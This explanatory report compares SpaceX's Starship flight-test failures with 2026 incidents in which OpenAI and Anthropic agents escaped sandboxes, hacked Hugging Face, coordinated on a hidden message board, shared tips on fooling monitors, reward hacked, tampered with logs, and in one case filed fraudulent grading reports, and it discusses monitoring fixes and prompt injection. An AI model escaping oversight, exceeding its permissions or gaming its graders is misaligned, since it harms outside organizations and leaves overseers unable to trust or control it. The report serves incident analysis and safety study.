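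The sense line is the best evidence for complacency, because SpaceX left an unnecessary part in the design without testing it enough. But one poor review does not show that reviews had got worse. NASA's staff also missed the problem, even though their agency had lost two shuttles.

SpaceX's internal records could better distinguish these explanations. If success had made people complacent, the records should contain more untested changes and skipped inspections as the run grew longer, and far fewer after July 2024. If SpaceX took the risks deliberately, the records should include engineers' notes from before each flight on what might go wrong and which missions were too important for the trial. If the events happened by chance, the rate of faults per launch should have stayed about the same, including faults that inspectors caught before they did harm.

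## Starship: flight tests in which failure is expected

SpaceX expects to lose some rockets in testing. It is developing Starship, its largest rocket, by flying prototypes early, finding out what breaks and changing the next one. This is worthwhile only if SpaceX learns enough from the failures to justify their cost, which depends partly on whether it could have learned the same things more cheaply. Critics had already asked this about its first rocket, the Falcon 1.

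### Falcon 1 and the lessons already on record

The Falcon 1 failed on its first three flights, between 2006 and 2008, and reached orbit on its fourth. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* matches each failure to one from the 1950s or 1960s:

- On the first flight, an aluminium tubing connection failed, and SpaceX switched to stainless steel. Engineers on the Atlas missile had made the same switch about 50 years earlier.
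- On the second, propellant sloshing in a tank sent the rocket out of control. The same thing had happened to a Jupiter missile, just after its programme manager told a questioner that it had no slosh.
- On the third, the first stage kept producing a little thrust after its engine shut down, and it hit the second stage. An Atlas and a Thor had overtaken their payloads in the 1960s for the same reason.

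The first match is weak, because engine heat melted the Atlas tubing and heat did not cause the Falcon 1 failure. The other two are close, so SpaceX lost two rockets to problems other engineers had already encountered. It seems to have learned from a more recent failure, in which a Delta 3 crashed after running out of hydraulic fluid. The Falcon 1's hydraulic system used the rocket's own fuel instead of a separate fluid, and The Space Review assumes that the Delta 3 crash was the reason.

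According to the same article, nobody had written the older lessons down, and the people who remembered them were retiring. The Space Review's *Actually, we need more successful failures* (2006) adds that the US Air Force had kept many of its own lessons secret. To encourage witnesses to be honest, the Air Force kept its failure reports out of disciplinary cases. It printed about a dozen copies of each and withheld them even from the rocket's manufacturer. In 1982 its safety centre ordered every copy but its own destroyed. This secrecy may have encouraged honest answers, but it kept other engineers from learning what investigators had found.

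Madsen and Desai found that, on average, launch organizations learned from one another's failures, but the Falcon 1 shows that this learning is not automatic. The Space Review reports that engineers at private companies often dismiss another company's failure because their own hardware is different. They may be right, but they cannot check without knowing what caused the failure.

### Fifteen flights

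Starship's booster, called Super Heavy, has 33 Raptor engines. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, has six. SpaceX plans to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. The table covers every flight up to mid-November 2026.

| Flight | Date | Version | Ship | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 2023 | 1 | Lost before the stages separated | Lost with the ship |
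| 2 | Nov 2023 | 1 | Lost late in its engine burn | Lost after separation |
| 3 | Mar 2024 | 1 | Lost during re-entry | Lost just above the sea |
| 4 | Jun 2024 | 1 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 5 | Oct 2024 | 1 | Controlled splashdown | Caught |
| 6 | Nov 2024 | 1 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 7 | Jan 2025 | 2 | Lost during its engine burn | Caught |
| 8 | Mar 2025 | 2 | Lost during its engine burn | Caught |
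| 9 | May 2025 | 2 | Lost control in space, broke up on re-entry | Lost during its landing burn |
| 10 | Aug 2025 | 2 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 11 | Oct 2025 | 2 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 12 | May 2026 | 3 | Controlled splashdown | Hit the sea at high speed |
| 13 | Jul 2026 | 3 | Controlled splashdown | Hit the sea at high speed |
| 14 | Sep 2026 | 3 | Reached orbit, controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
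| 15 | Nov 2026 | 3 | Reached orbit, caught | Missed its catch, landed at sea and exploded |

These flights are hard to classify as successes or failures. SpaceX called the first a success because the flight's main goal was to clear the launch pad, although the rocket lasted only four minutes. Only Flights 14 and 15 can be judged by the usual definition of a launch failure, because they aimed to put satellites into a lasting orbit, and both did.

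A simpler test is whether the ship stayed under control until the end of its flight. SpaceX lost the first three ships of version 1 but none of the next three, and the first three of version 2 but neither of the next two. If the order of outcomes within each version were random, all the losses would come first in both versions only one time in 200. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because we noticed the pattern before calculating its odds, but the ships very probably improved.

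However, much of the progress with version 1 did not carry over to version 2. Version 3 started better, with no ship lost in four flights, but with so few flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a ship is still 53% per flight.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Flight 7 was the first flight of the version 2 ship. *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'* (Wall, 2025) gives SpaceX's account of the explosion. Vibration several times stronger than in ground tests strained the propulsion system, and propellant leaked into a space above the engines. Fires there shut down all but one engine. SpaceX then fired the next ship's engines on the ground for 60 seconds to work out what to change.

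SpaceX launched Flight 8 seven weeks after Flight 7 and lost the ship at nearly the same point in the flight. This time the company blamed a hardware failure in one of the central engines, according to Australian Aviation's *Raptor engine failure caused Starship explosion*. The ship on Flight 9 finished its engine burn but then leaked propellant and began to spin.

In June 2025, the ship meant for Flight 10 exploded on a test stand. NASASpaceflight (2025) describes an explosion near the top of the vehicle and another seconds later as the remaining propellant ignited. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that SpaceX found causes and remedies for both this explosion and the loss of Flight 9's ship.

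| Loss | Cause given by SpaceX | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 7 ship | Vibration, then leaks and fires | Changed fuel lines and thrust, more vents, a nitrogen system to prevent fires |
| Flight 8 ship | An engine failed, and propellants mixed and ignited | Tighter engine joints, another nitrogen system, better propellant drains |
| Flight 9 ship | A part that feeds gas into the methane tank broke | Redesigned part |
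| Ship on the test stand | A damaged nitrogen tank burst | Lower tank pressure, more inspections and tests |
| Flight 12 booster | Most of the engines that failed to restart did so during start-up | Changed start sequence |
| Flight 15 booster | Too little propellant left for the return | Better engines and an earlier engine shutdown, both planned |

The last explanation is Musk's statement that the engines had slightly underperformed, which Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026) quoted a day after the launch. His account may change, because IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reported that SpaceX was still investigating why the booster ran low.

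### New faults and returning ones

SpaceX said the losses on Flights 7 and 8 had "distinctly different" causes, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results*. But Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* (2025) argues that Flights 7, 8 and 9 had essentially the same kind of mishap, with leaks, fires or explosions in the fuel system. Both can be true, because different parts can fail in the same general way. A fire had also led to the loss of the ship on Flight 2.

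After Flight 7, SpaceX changed the fuel lines and tried to make the area around the engines safer if propellant leaked again. The second change should have helped against leaks from any cause, but the next ship was also lost after a fire. Online posts claimed that an insider had again blamed vibration, but nobody has confirmed this. SpaceX did not publish the details of the failed engine, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two losses had in common.

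The nitrogen tank that burst was a carbon-fibre-wrapped pressure vessel, the same general type as the helium bottle that destroyed a Falcon 9 on the pad in 2016. In Spaceflight Now's *Next Starship explodes on test stand*, SpaceX says that the vessels on the two rockets have nothing in common. The technical causes look different, but SpaceX already knew that a damaged vessel of this type could destroy a rocket, and it tightened its inspections of Starship's vessels only after the tank burst.

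The booster's most persistent problem has been restarting its engines. Engines shut down or failed to light after separation on Flights 2, 3 and 8. On Flight 12, only 20 of the 33 engines restarted for the burn back towards the launch site, and only one lit for the landing. SpaceX then made the start sequence less sensitive to small differences in timing when the stages separate, according to 24tv.ua's *Starship не полетів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The fix seems to have solved part of the problem. On Flight 13, the return burn went normally, but three of the 13 landing engines did not light and five more shut down.

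The same report describes an earlier attempt to launch Flight 13, when computers stopped the countdown after four booster engines failed to start. This safeguard revealed the fault without the loss of a rocket, and SpaceX replaced two engines and flew eight days later.

### When a failure teaches

Engineers learn most from a failure when they have good data on it, can find its cause, can tolerate the loss, and wait for the findings before trying again. SpaceX has met these conditions on some flights but not others.

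On Flight 9, sensors recorded the pressure falling in the methane tank and rising in the nose just above it, which helped investigators trace the leak to one part. They then reproduced the failure on the ground. After Flight 8, SpaceX ran more than 100 long engine firings, according to The Space Bucket's *We Now Know Exactly What Caused The Loss of Starship Flight 8*. Tests like these matter because a plausible explanation can be wrong. In 1991 an upper-stage engine on an Atlas rocket failed to start. The Space Review reports that the manufacturer identified a cause and fixed it to everyone's satisfaction, but the same failure happened the next year. Further tests showed that the company's own changes to improve performance were partly to blame.

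SpaceX can usually accept losing a ship, because nobody is on board and it builds them cheaply. But a failure can also damage the launch site or delay later flights. Flight 1 badly damaged the launch pad, a risk SpaceX had seen beforehand. Lawler's *Spacex starship test flight launch news updates* reports that Musk had earlier said building the pad without a flame diverter, a structure that channels exhaust away, "could turn out to be a mistake". SpaceX learned from the damage and added a water system under the pad before Flight 2. The explosion of June 2025 delayed Flight 10 by about two months.

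SpaceX launched Flight 8 before the formal inquiry into Flight 7 had closed, and Flight 9 before the inquiry into Flight 8 had closed, according to The Space Review's *Starship setbacks and strategies* (2025). It had announced a probable cause each time, but it may still have hurried. A reader's comment on the space blog Behind the Black quotes the journalist Eric Berger, whose sources said the engineers were under immense pressure to fix the Flight 7 problem quickly.

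SpaceX waited 49 days after Flight 7, then lost the Flight 8 ship during its engine burn. It waited 82 days before Flight 9, whose ship completed its burn, and 91 days before Flight 10, whose ship completed its flight. The ships got further after longer waits, which fits Desai and Madsen's finding that a slower pace helps after a failure, but three intervals are too few to separate the effect of waiting from that of experience.

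### Experiments with unclear causes

The strongest evidence against frequent failure comes from smartphone apps. Schulze, Barlow and Angus (2019), in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, studied developers on the Google Play app store, where failures are common and their causes are often unclear. On average, the more failed experiments an organization had run, the less likely its next one was to succeed.

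This does not necessarily mean that failure made the developers worse. Weak developers probably fail more often both before and after any given app, and perhaps nobody learns why users ignored it. But Bennett and Snyder's artefact is an unlikely explanation, because it makes past failures look helpful.

Schulze and colleagues also found that organizations were more likely to learn from failed experiments when those experiments were less novel. This makes sense because an engineer who changes one part knows where to look when the next test fails. SpaceX changed both the ship's structure and its electronics for Flight 7. Flight 12 had new engines, new control systems and a new launch pad, and Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) describes engine trouble from early in the ascent. SpaceX lost a stage on each flight. Changing less at a time would make causes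 easier to find but would take more flights to introduce the same improvements.

App developers learned more when they experimented quickly, which seems to conflict with the finding for launches. The difference may be how long it takes to find the cause of a failure. A developer can release a revised app and see the response within days, but rocket engineers may need weeks to examine data and test parts, so a fast schedule can mean they fly again before they know what to change.

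*Failure is an option* (Vittori, Natalicchio and colleagues, 2024) is more positive. It studies how SpaceX developed reusable Falcon 9 boosters and concludes that deliberate experiments can lead to major innovations, provided the company has structured ways to plan them, analyse failures and share what it learns. It warns against failing on purpose merely to rule out a method, and against trying to perfect every experiment before running it.

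However, Vittori and colleagues chose SpaceX because it had already succeeded. Another company with the same attitude to failure might have run out of money after losing three rockets, and their study includes no such company for comparison. The Falcon 9 landing attempts were also unusually cheap experiments. SpaceX tried to land each booster only after it had finished its part of the customer's launch, so a crash destroyed a stage that other launch companies would have thrown away.

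### Costs to people outside the company

When the ship broke up on Flight 7, debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands. Patton (2025), in *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed*, reports no injuries and minor damage to one vehicle. According to the Starship SpaceX Wiki, a fan-run site, the FAA slowed, diverted or held aircraft near the debris, and some pilots asked to divert because they were low on fuel. After Flight 8, four Florida airports, including Miami and Orlando, temporarily stopped departures to or from their area, Australian Aviation reported.

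According to Space Insider's *SpaceX Engineers Offer Lessons Learned*, SpaceX said that debris from Flight 7 landed inside the area set aside for it, and the company worked with the islands' government on the clean-up. This is better than debris landing outside that area, but people in the area still bore some of the risk and cost of a test that mainly benefited SpaceX.

A company that doesn't pay all of these costs may also fly sooner than is best overall. Suppose another month of testing would cost $10 million and reduce the chance of losing a ship by ten percentage points. If a loss costs the company $80 million, the extra testing saves it $8 million on average, which is less than the testing costs, so the company does better by flying now. If the loss also costs airlines and others $40 million, the average saving rises to $12 million, and waiting is better overall. A regulator can correct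 for this by making the company wait or by reducing the harm to others.

The FAA oversaw SpaceX's investigation of Flight 7, which also involved NASA, the US Space Force and the National Transportation Safety Board. SpaceX identified 11 corrective actions. Before Flight 9, the FAA enlarged the hazard area and moved the launch outside peak travel times, according to Fortune (2025). But it let SpaceX fly before formal inquiries had closed. As with the Falcon 9 in 2024, its approval concerned public safety, not the next flight's chance of success.

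The FAA also exempts some expected damage from investigation. The Space Review reports that SpaceX deliberately put the Flight 9 booster through stressful manoeuvres, and that the FAA required no inquiry when it broke up. This differs from NASA's treatment of burned O-rings, because SpaceX and the FAA had agreed on the exception before the flight. Engineers could still miss a lesson if a booster breaks up for an unexpected reason, so the exception works best if they check that the loss happened in the way they had planned for.

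### The case for flying early, and the critics

SpaceX argues that flights provide information it cannot get otherwise. "Success comes from what we learn," it said after losing the ship on Flight 7, as reported in The Journal of Space Commerce's *Starship Flight Test 7 Ends Spectacularly*. Berger told Texas Standard that the company builds Starships for far less than conventional rockets cost, so it can fly quickly and learn from the data. In *SpaceX rockets keep exploding. Is that normal?* (2025), the space policy expert Wendy Whitman Cobb says this much failure is not unusual when developing a large rocket.

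The argument is strongest for re-entry, because ground tests cannot fully reproduce the heat and forces on a whole ship. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025* (2025) reports that SpaceX removed some heat-shield tiles before Flight 11 to see how the ship would cope. The ship came through mostly undamaged. Engineers could learn from the result because they had chosen the fault and knew where to look for its effects. On later flights, satellites released from the ship carried cameras to photograph its heat shield. After Flight 14, SpaceX added stronger tile attachments, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Targets Nov. 13 for Starship Flight 15 Double Catch* (2026).

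The argument is weaker for the broken part on Flight 9 and the burst nitrogen tank. SpaceX reproduced the first failure on the ground and responded to the second with inspections and pressure tests. More ground tests and inspections beforehand might have saved both ships, though it is easier to choose the right test after something has broken.

Some people doubt that flight tests can fix Starship's underlying problem. In Scientific American, the SpaceX critic Will Lockett argued that the company has made the rocket too light to withstand its own vibrations. SpaceX wants the empty structure to make up about 5% of each stage's fuelled mass, compared with about 10% for a typical rocket. Jonathan McDowell saw no insurmountable obstacle, but said that every part added to fix a fault also reduces the payload.

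The ship has since reached orbit twice, and Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the tower caught a returning ship for the first time. The predicted fragility has not stopped it from working. But Flights 14 and 15 each carried about 44 tonnes, less than half of the 100 to 150 tonnes SpaceX is aiming for. SpaceX may have chosen a light load for early orbital flights, so we can't tell from these two how much the repairs have reduced the ship's payload capacity.

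Failing early has not kept the programme on schedule. A SpaceX manager had hoped for up to 25 launches in 2025, but there were five. NASA expected SpaceX to transfer propellant between two ships in orbit by early 2025, but SpaceX still had not done so by mid-November 2026. According to Scientific American, a government watchdog found in March 2026 that SpaceX was behind on the version of Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon. A more cautious method might have taken even longer, but nobody has built a comparable rocket that way, so there is no direct comparison.

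## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how long they went unnoticed

SpaceX knows within seconds when it has lost a Starship, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, took days or months to learn that their own systems had got into other organizations' computers. The first half of the year had looked uneventful from outside.

The incidents involved agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories. According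 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI says it connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, while following up an alert about activity on its systems. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

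| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Became public | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | 30 July | Paused cyber evaluations, set rules for outside testers |
| Agents edit public wikis (OpenAI) | May to July | Unclear | September | Edits to one wiki stopped after visits linked to OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | By November | No specific change reported |
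| Four cases, including a download of hospital data and an unauthorized payment (OpenAI) | June | Three of them in August or September | October | Blocked live internet access in training and testing |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Stopped the evaluation, paused some training for two weeks |
| Agent leaves a training run and contacts an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes | Late September | Paused more training and testing |

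OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to recognize the agents as its own, which was faster than in most of the other cases. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, according to CTech, and Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October. The earliest was from January and most were from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

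Outsiders sometimes noticed the incidents first. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki, where the agents shared tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site, so someone at the company may have known about them before the researchers published in September. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described activity on more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

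The Medicare case is the least well documented. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the complaint cites Australian government websites, which probably include the Medicare portal.

The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

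The number of known incidents rose sharply in the autumn. Much of the increase came from people searching old records, so the rise is not evidence that agents were behaving worse.

### Failures in testing, not in released products

None of the incidents in the table appears to have come from a customer using a released product, so a count of AI model launches would miss them all. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, also took part, but in a test version without its usual safeguards.

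Anthropic's three incidents also happened in testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. An outside company ran the tests, and its sandbox was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions.

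OpenAI argues that its products were much safer than the models in its tests. When it repeated the Hugging Face evaluation with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's product safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the attack. It appears to have started monitoring its products for this kind of misbehaviour only in September, with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Before then, it would have found it harder to detect a similar failure by a released model.

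Some failures also occurred when OpenAI's staff used a new model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

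On 20 July, the day its staff traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published this account and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The statement may still have been accurate, because it covered staff use of one model and not testing. But OpenAI had until then mainly monitored staff use of coding agents, so the statement covered the part of its work that it watched most closely.

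### How staff read the earlier signs

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

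On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

On 4 July, the agents' activity made that server unavailable. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

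OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Its staff seem to have treated each event as a security fault to repair, without establishing why so many agents were looking for a way out. NASA had a similar problem after Columbia, when it removed one source of falling foam and then lost foam from another. It is less clear that OpenAI's case was normalization of deviance, because OpenAI does not explain in its report why the on-call staff thought the June evaluation could continue.

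KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, citing Reuters, says staff had warned executives and the board for years about weak internal security. Many of those warnings concerned leaks of confidential information, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape.

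Anthropic had acted on some early signs. In February it threw away three days of a model's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use. A company-wide security effort that spring also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of the records from such evaluations, after the evaluations had finished.

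### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Both companies partly blamed reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an automated grader rewards good results. If the model cheats and the grader misses it, the model gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

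OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the research model. The model had also learned to probe its surroundings when the expected tools did not work.

Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but the pattern suggests that agents mostly turned to one another when they were stuck.

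METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports much of this account. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

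The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. METR therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is the main source for what staff saw in May and how they reacted in June.

To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several released models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. However, flawed tasks were much more concentrated in the experiment than in ordinary training, so it cannot show how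 much rewarded cheating contributed to the real incidents.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation soon after the July alert, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It also moved about a quarter of the engineers who ran its production systems to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources, quoted by Mediafax.

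OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes and extended automated monitoring to training and testing. The monitors read an agent's actions and its written reasoning, or chain of thought. They are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff called in for a serious alert can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

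An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff who received an alert let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's plan therefore also sets thresholds for escalating problems and specifies who can stop an experiment. These rules address the June failure more directly than better detection does.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused riskier training tasks for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow these rules:

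- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to look for a way out of the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

The first rule addresses the mistake behind the July disclosures, and the third addresses a cause that OpenAI found in its own case. Anthropic was therefore learning partly from a competitor's failure, as launch organizations did in Madsen and Desai's study. It could do so within weeks because OpenAI had published the details.

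### Whether the changes held

The new controls had their first known serious test on 20 September. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

Detection was much faster than in July, but the response was still slow. Two hours is four times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed staff to rule out a real problem, although that limit applied only to the most severe alerts and this one may not have qualified. The agent escaped after OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes, so the repairs had not closed every way out.

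The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which CBS News also covered in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Either way, OpenAI had paused advanced training twice in about two months.

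OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters in September 2026. The decision is a better sign than the events of 20 September, because OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing the model. But it also suggests that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next. Earlier in September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs.

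On 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation, according to Forlini. OpenAI discovered and published this within ten days. But OpenAI relies on AI models to monitor other AI models, and this case shows that the monitoring models can also misbehave.

Monitoring also depends on how much of an agent's reasoning and actions people can see. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra seems to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the agent records it evaluated from July. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's and OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each group checked.

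The two autumn incidents were found quickly, but this may make detection look faster than it was. Many of the incidents from May and June took months to find, so others from September and October might still have been undiscovered in mid-November. Broader monitoring makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of this. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would also cover whether a developer's remedies address the root causes. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other organizations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

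## What an uneventful run of AI model launches teaches a lab

Until July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's model releases looked from outside like an unbroken run of successes. OpenAI argues that regular releases make AI safer because the company learns something from each one about the next. Critics think a run of uneventful releases mostly leads people to stop checking for problems.

### The case for releasing models often

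Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental tasks a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. Weak models would then reveal little about strong ones, so OpenAI mainly practised caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects steady progress, in which each model is a good guide to the next, and so argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

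The best example from OpenAI is a long-running model that got around its restrictions while staff were trying it out in 2026. Existing tests had missed this. Researchers turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave better in real use. Models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the researchers trained this one to remember them. They also built a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user would never have approved.

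OpenAI probably could not have learned all this without letting people use the model. But it learned from failures, and if the model had behaved well, researchers would have had no incidents to build tests from. The lessons also came from limited use by staff, so they support trying a model internally more than releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats these as separate stages, with close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release.

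An uneventful release may give staff useful practice at testing a model, monitoring it and withdrawing it if necessary. Rocket crews may learn the same way. The study of orbital launches found no clear benefit from past successes, but its statistics are in doubt.

Iterative deployment also depends on how closely the next model resembles the last. OpenAI warned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with several of the company's key assumptions but thought its document was strong if one accepted them.

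Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the document's burden of proof favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Some people who worked on Starliner similarly complained that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe. A run of quiet launches makes this burden harder to meet, because it leaves anyone who wants to delay the next launch with little evidence to point to.

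OpenAI has since moved closer to Brundage's position. In an essay published around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, it proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A clean record with earlier models would not be enough. However, the proposal is for standards that all developers would share, and it does not specify how much proof a release between two thresholds would need.

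### The case that quiet releases breed false confidence

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies treat AI models' output as reliable when it is not, and let agents take important actions based on it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually drop human checks.

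Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. He warns that organizations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison shared Rehberger's essay and asked whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic damage.

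Some of what Rehberger describes is complacency, such as when a company stops checking its agents because it has never seen one misbehave. Normalization of deviance better describes a company that knows its agents sometimes obey planted instructions but still connects them to staff email because no harm has followed. Its staff already know about the problem, so that company probably needs a rule about which behaviour is unacceptable.

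A good reply to Rehberger is that people should check an agent's work less as evidence builds up, but this applies only to risks that the evidence covers. If an agent has done 1,000 routine tasks without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for such tasks is 0.3%, and checking every one may no longer be worth the time. But if those tasks all involved ordinary emails, they are no evidence of how the agent would handle an email written to deceive it.

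Willison's own forecasts are another reason for doubt. According to *AI state of the union*, a summary of his 2026 interview for Lenny's Newsletter, he had by then predicted a "Challenger disaster" for AI three years in a row. He meant a catastrophic prompt injection attack. The attack on Hugging Face was not the disaster he predicted, because the agents were not following an attacker's hidden instructions.

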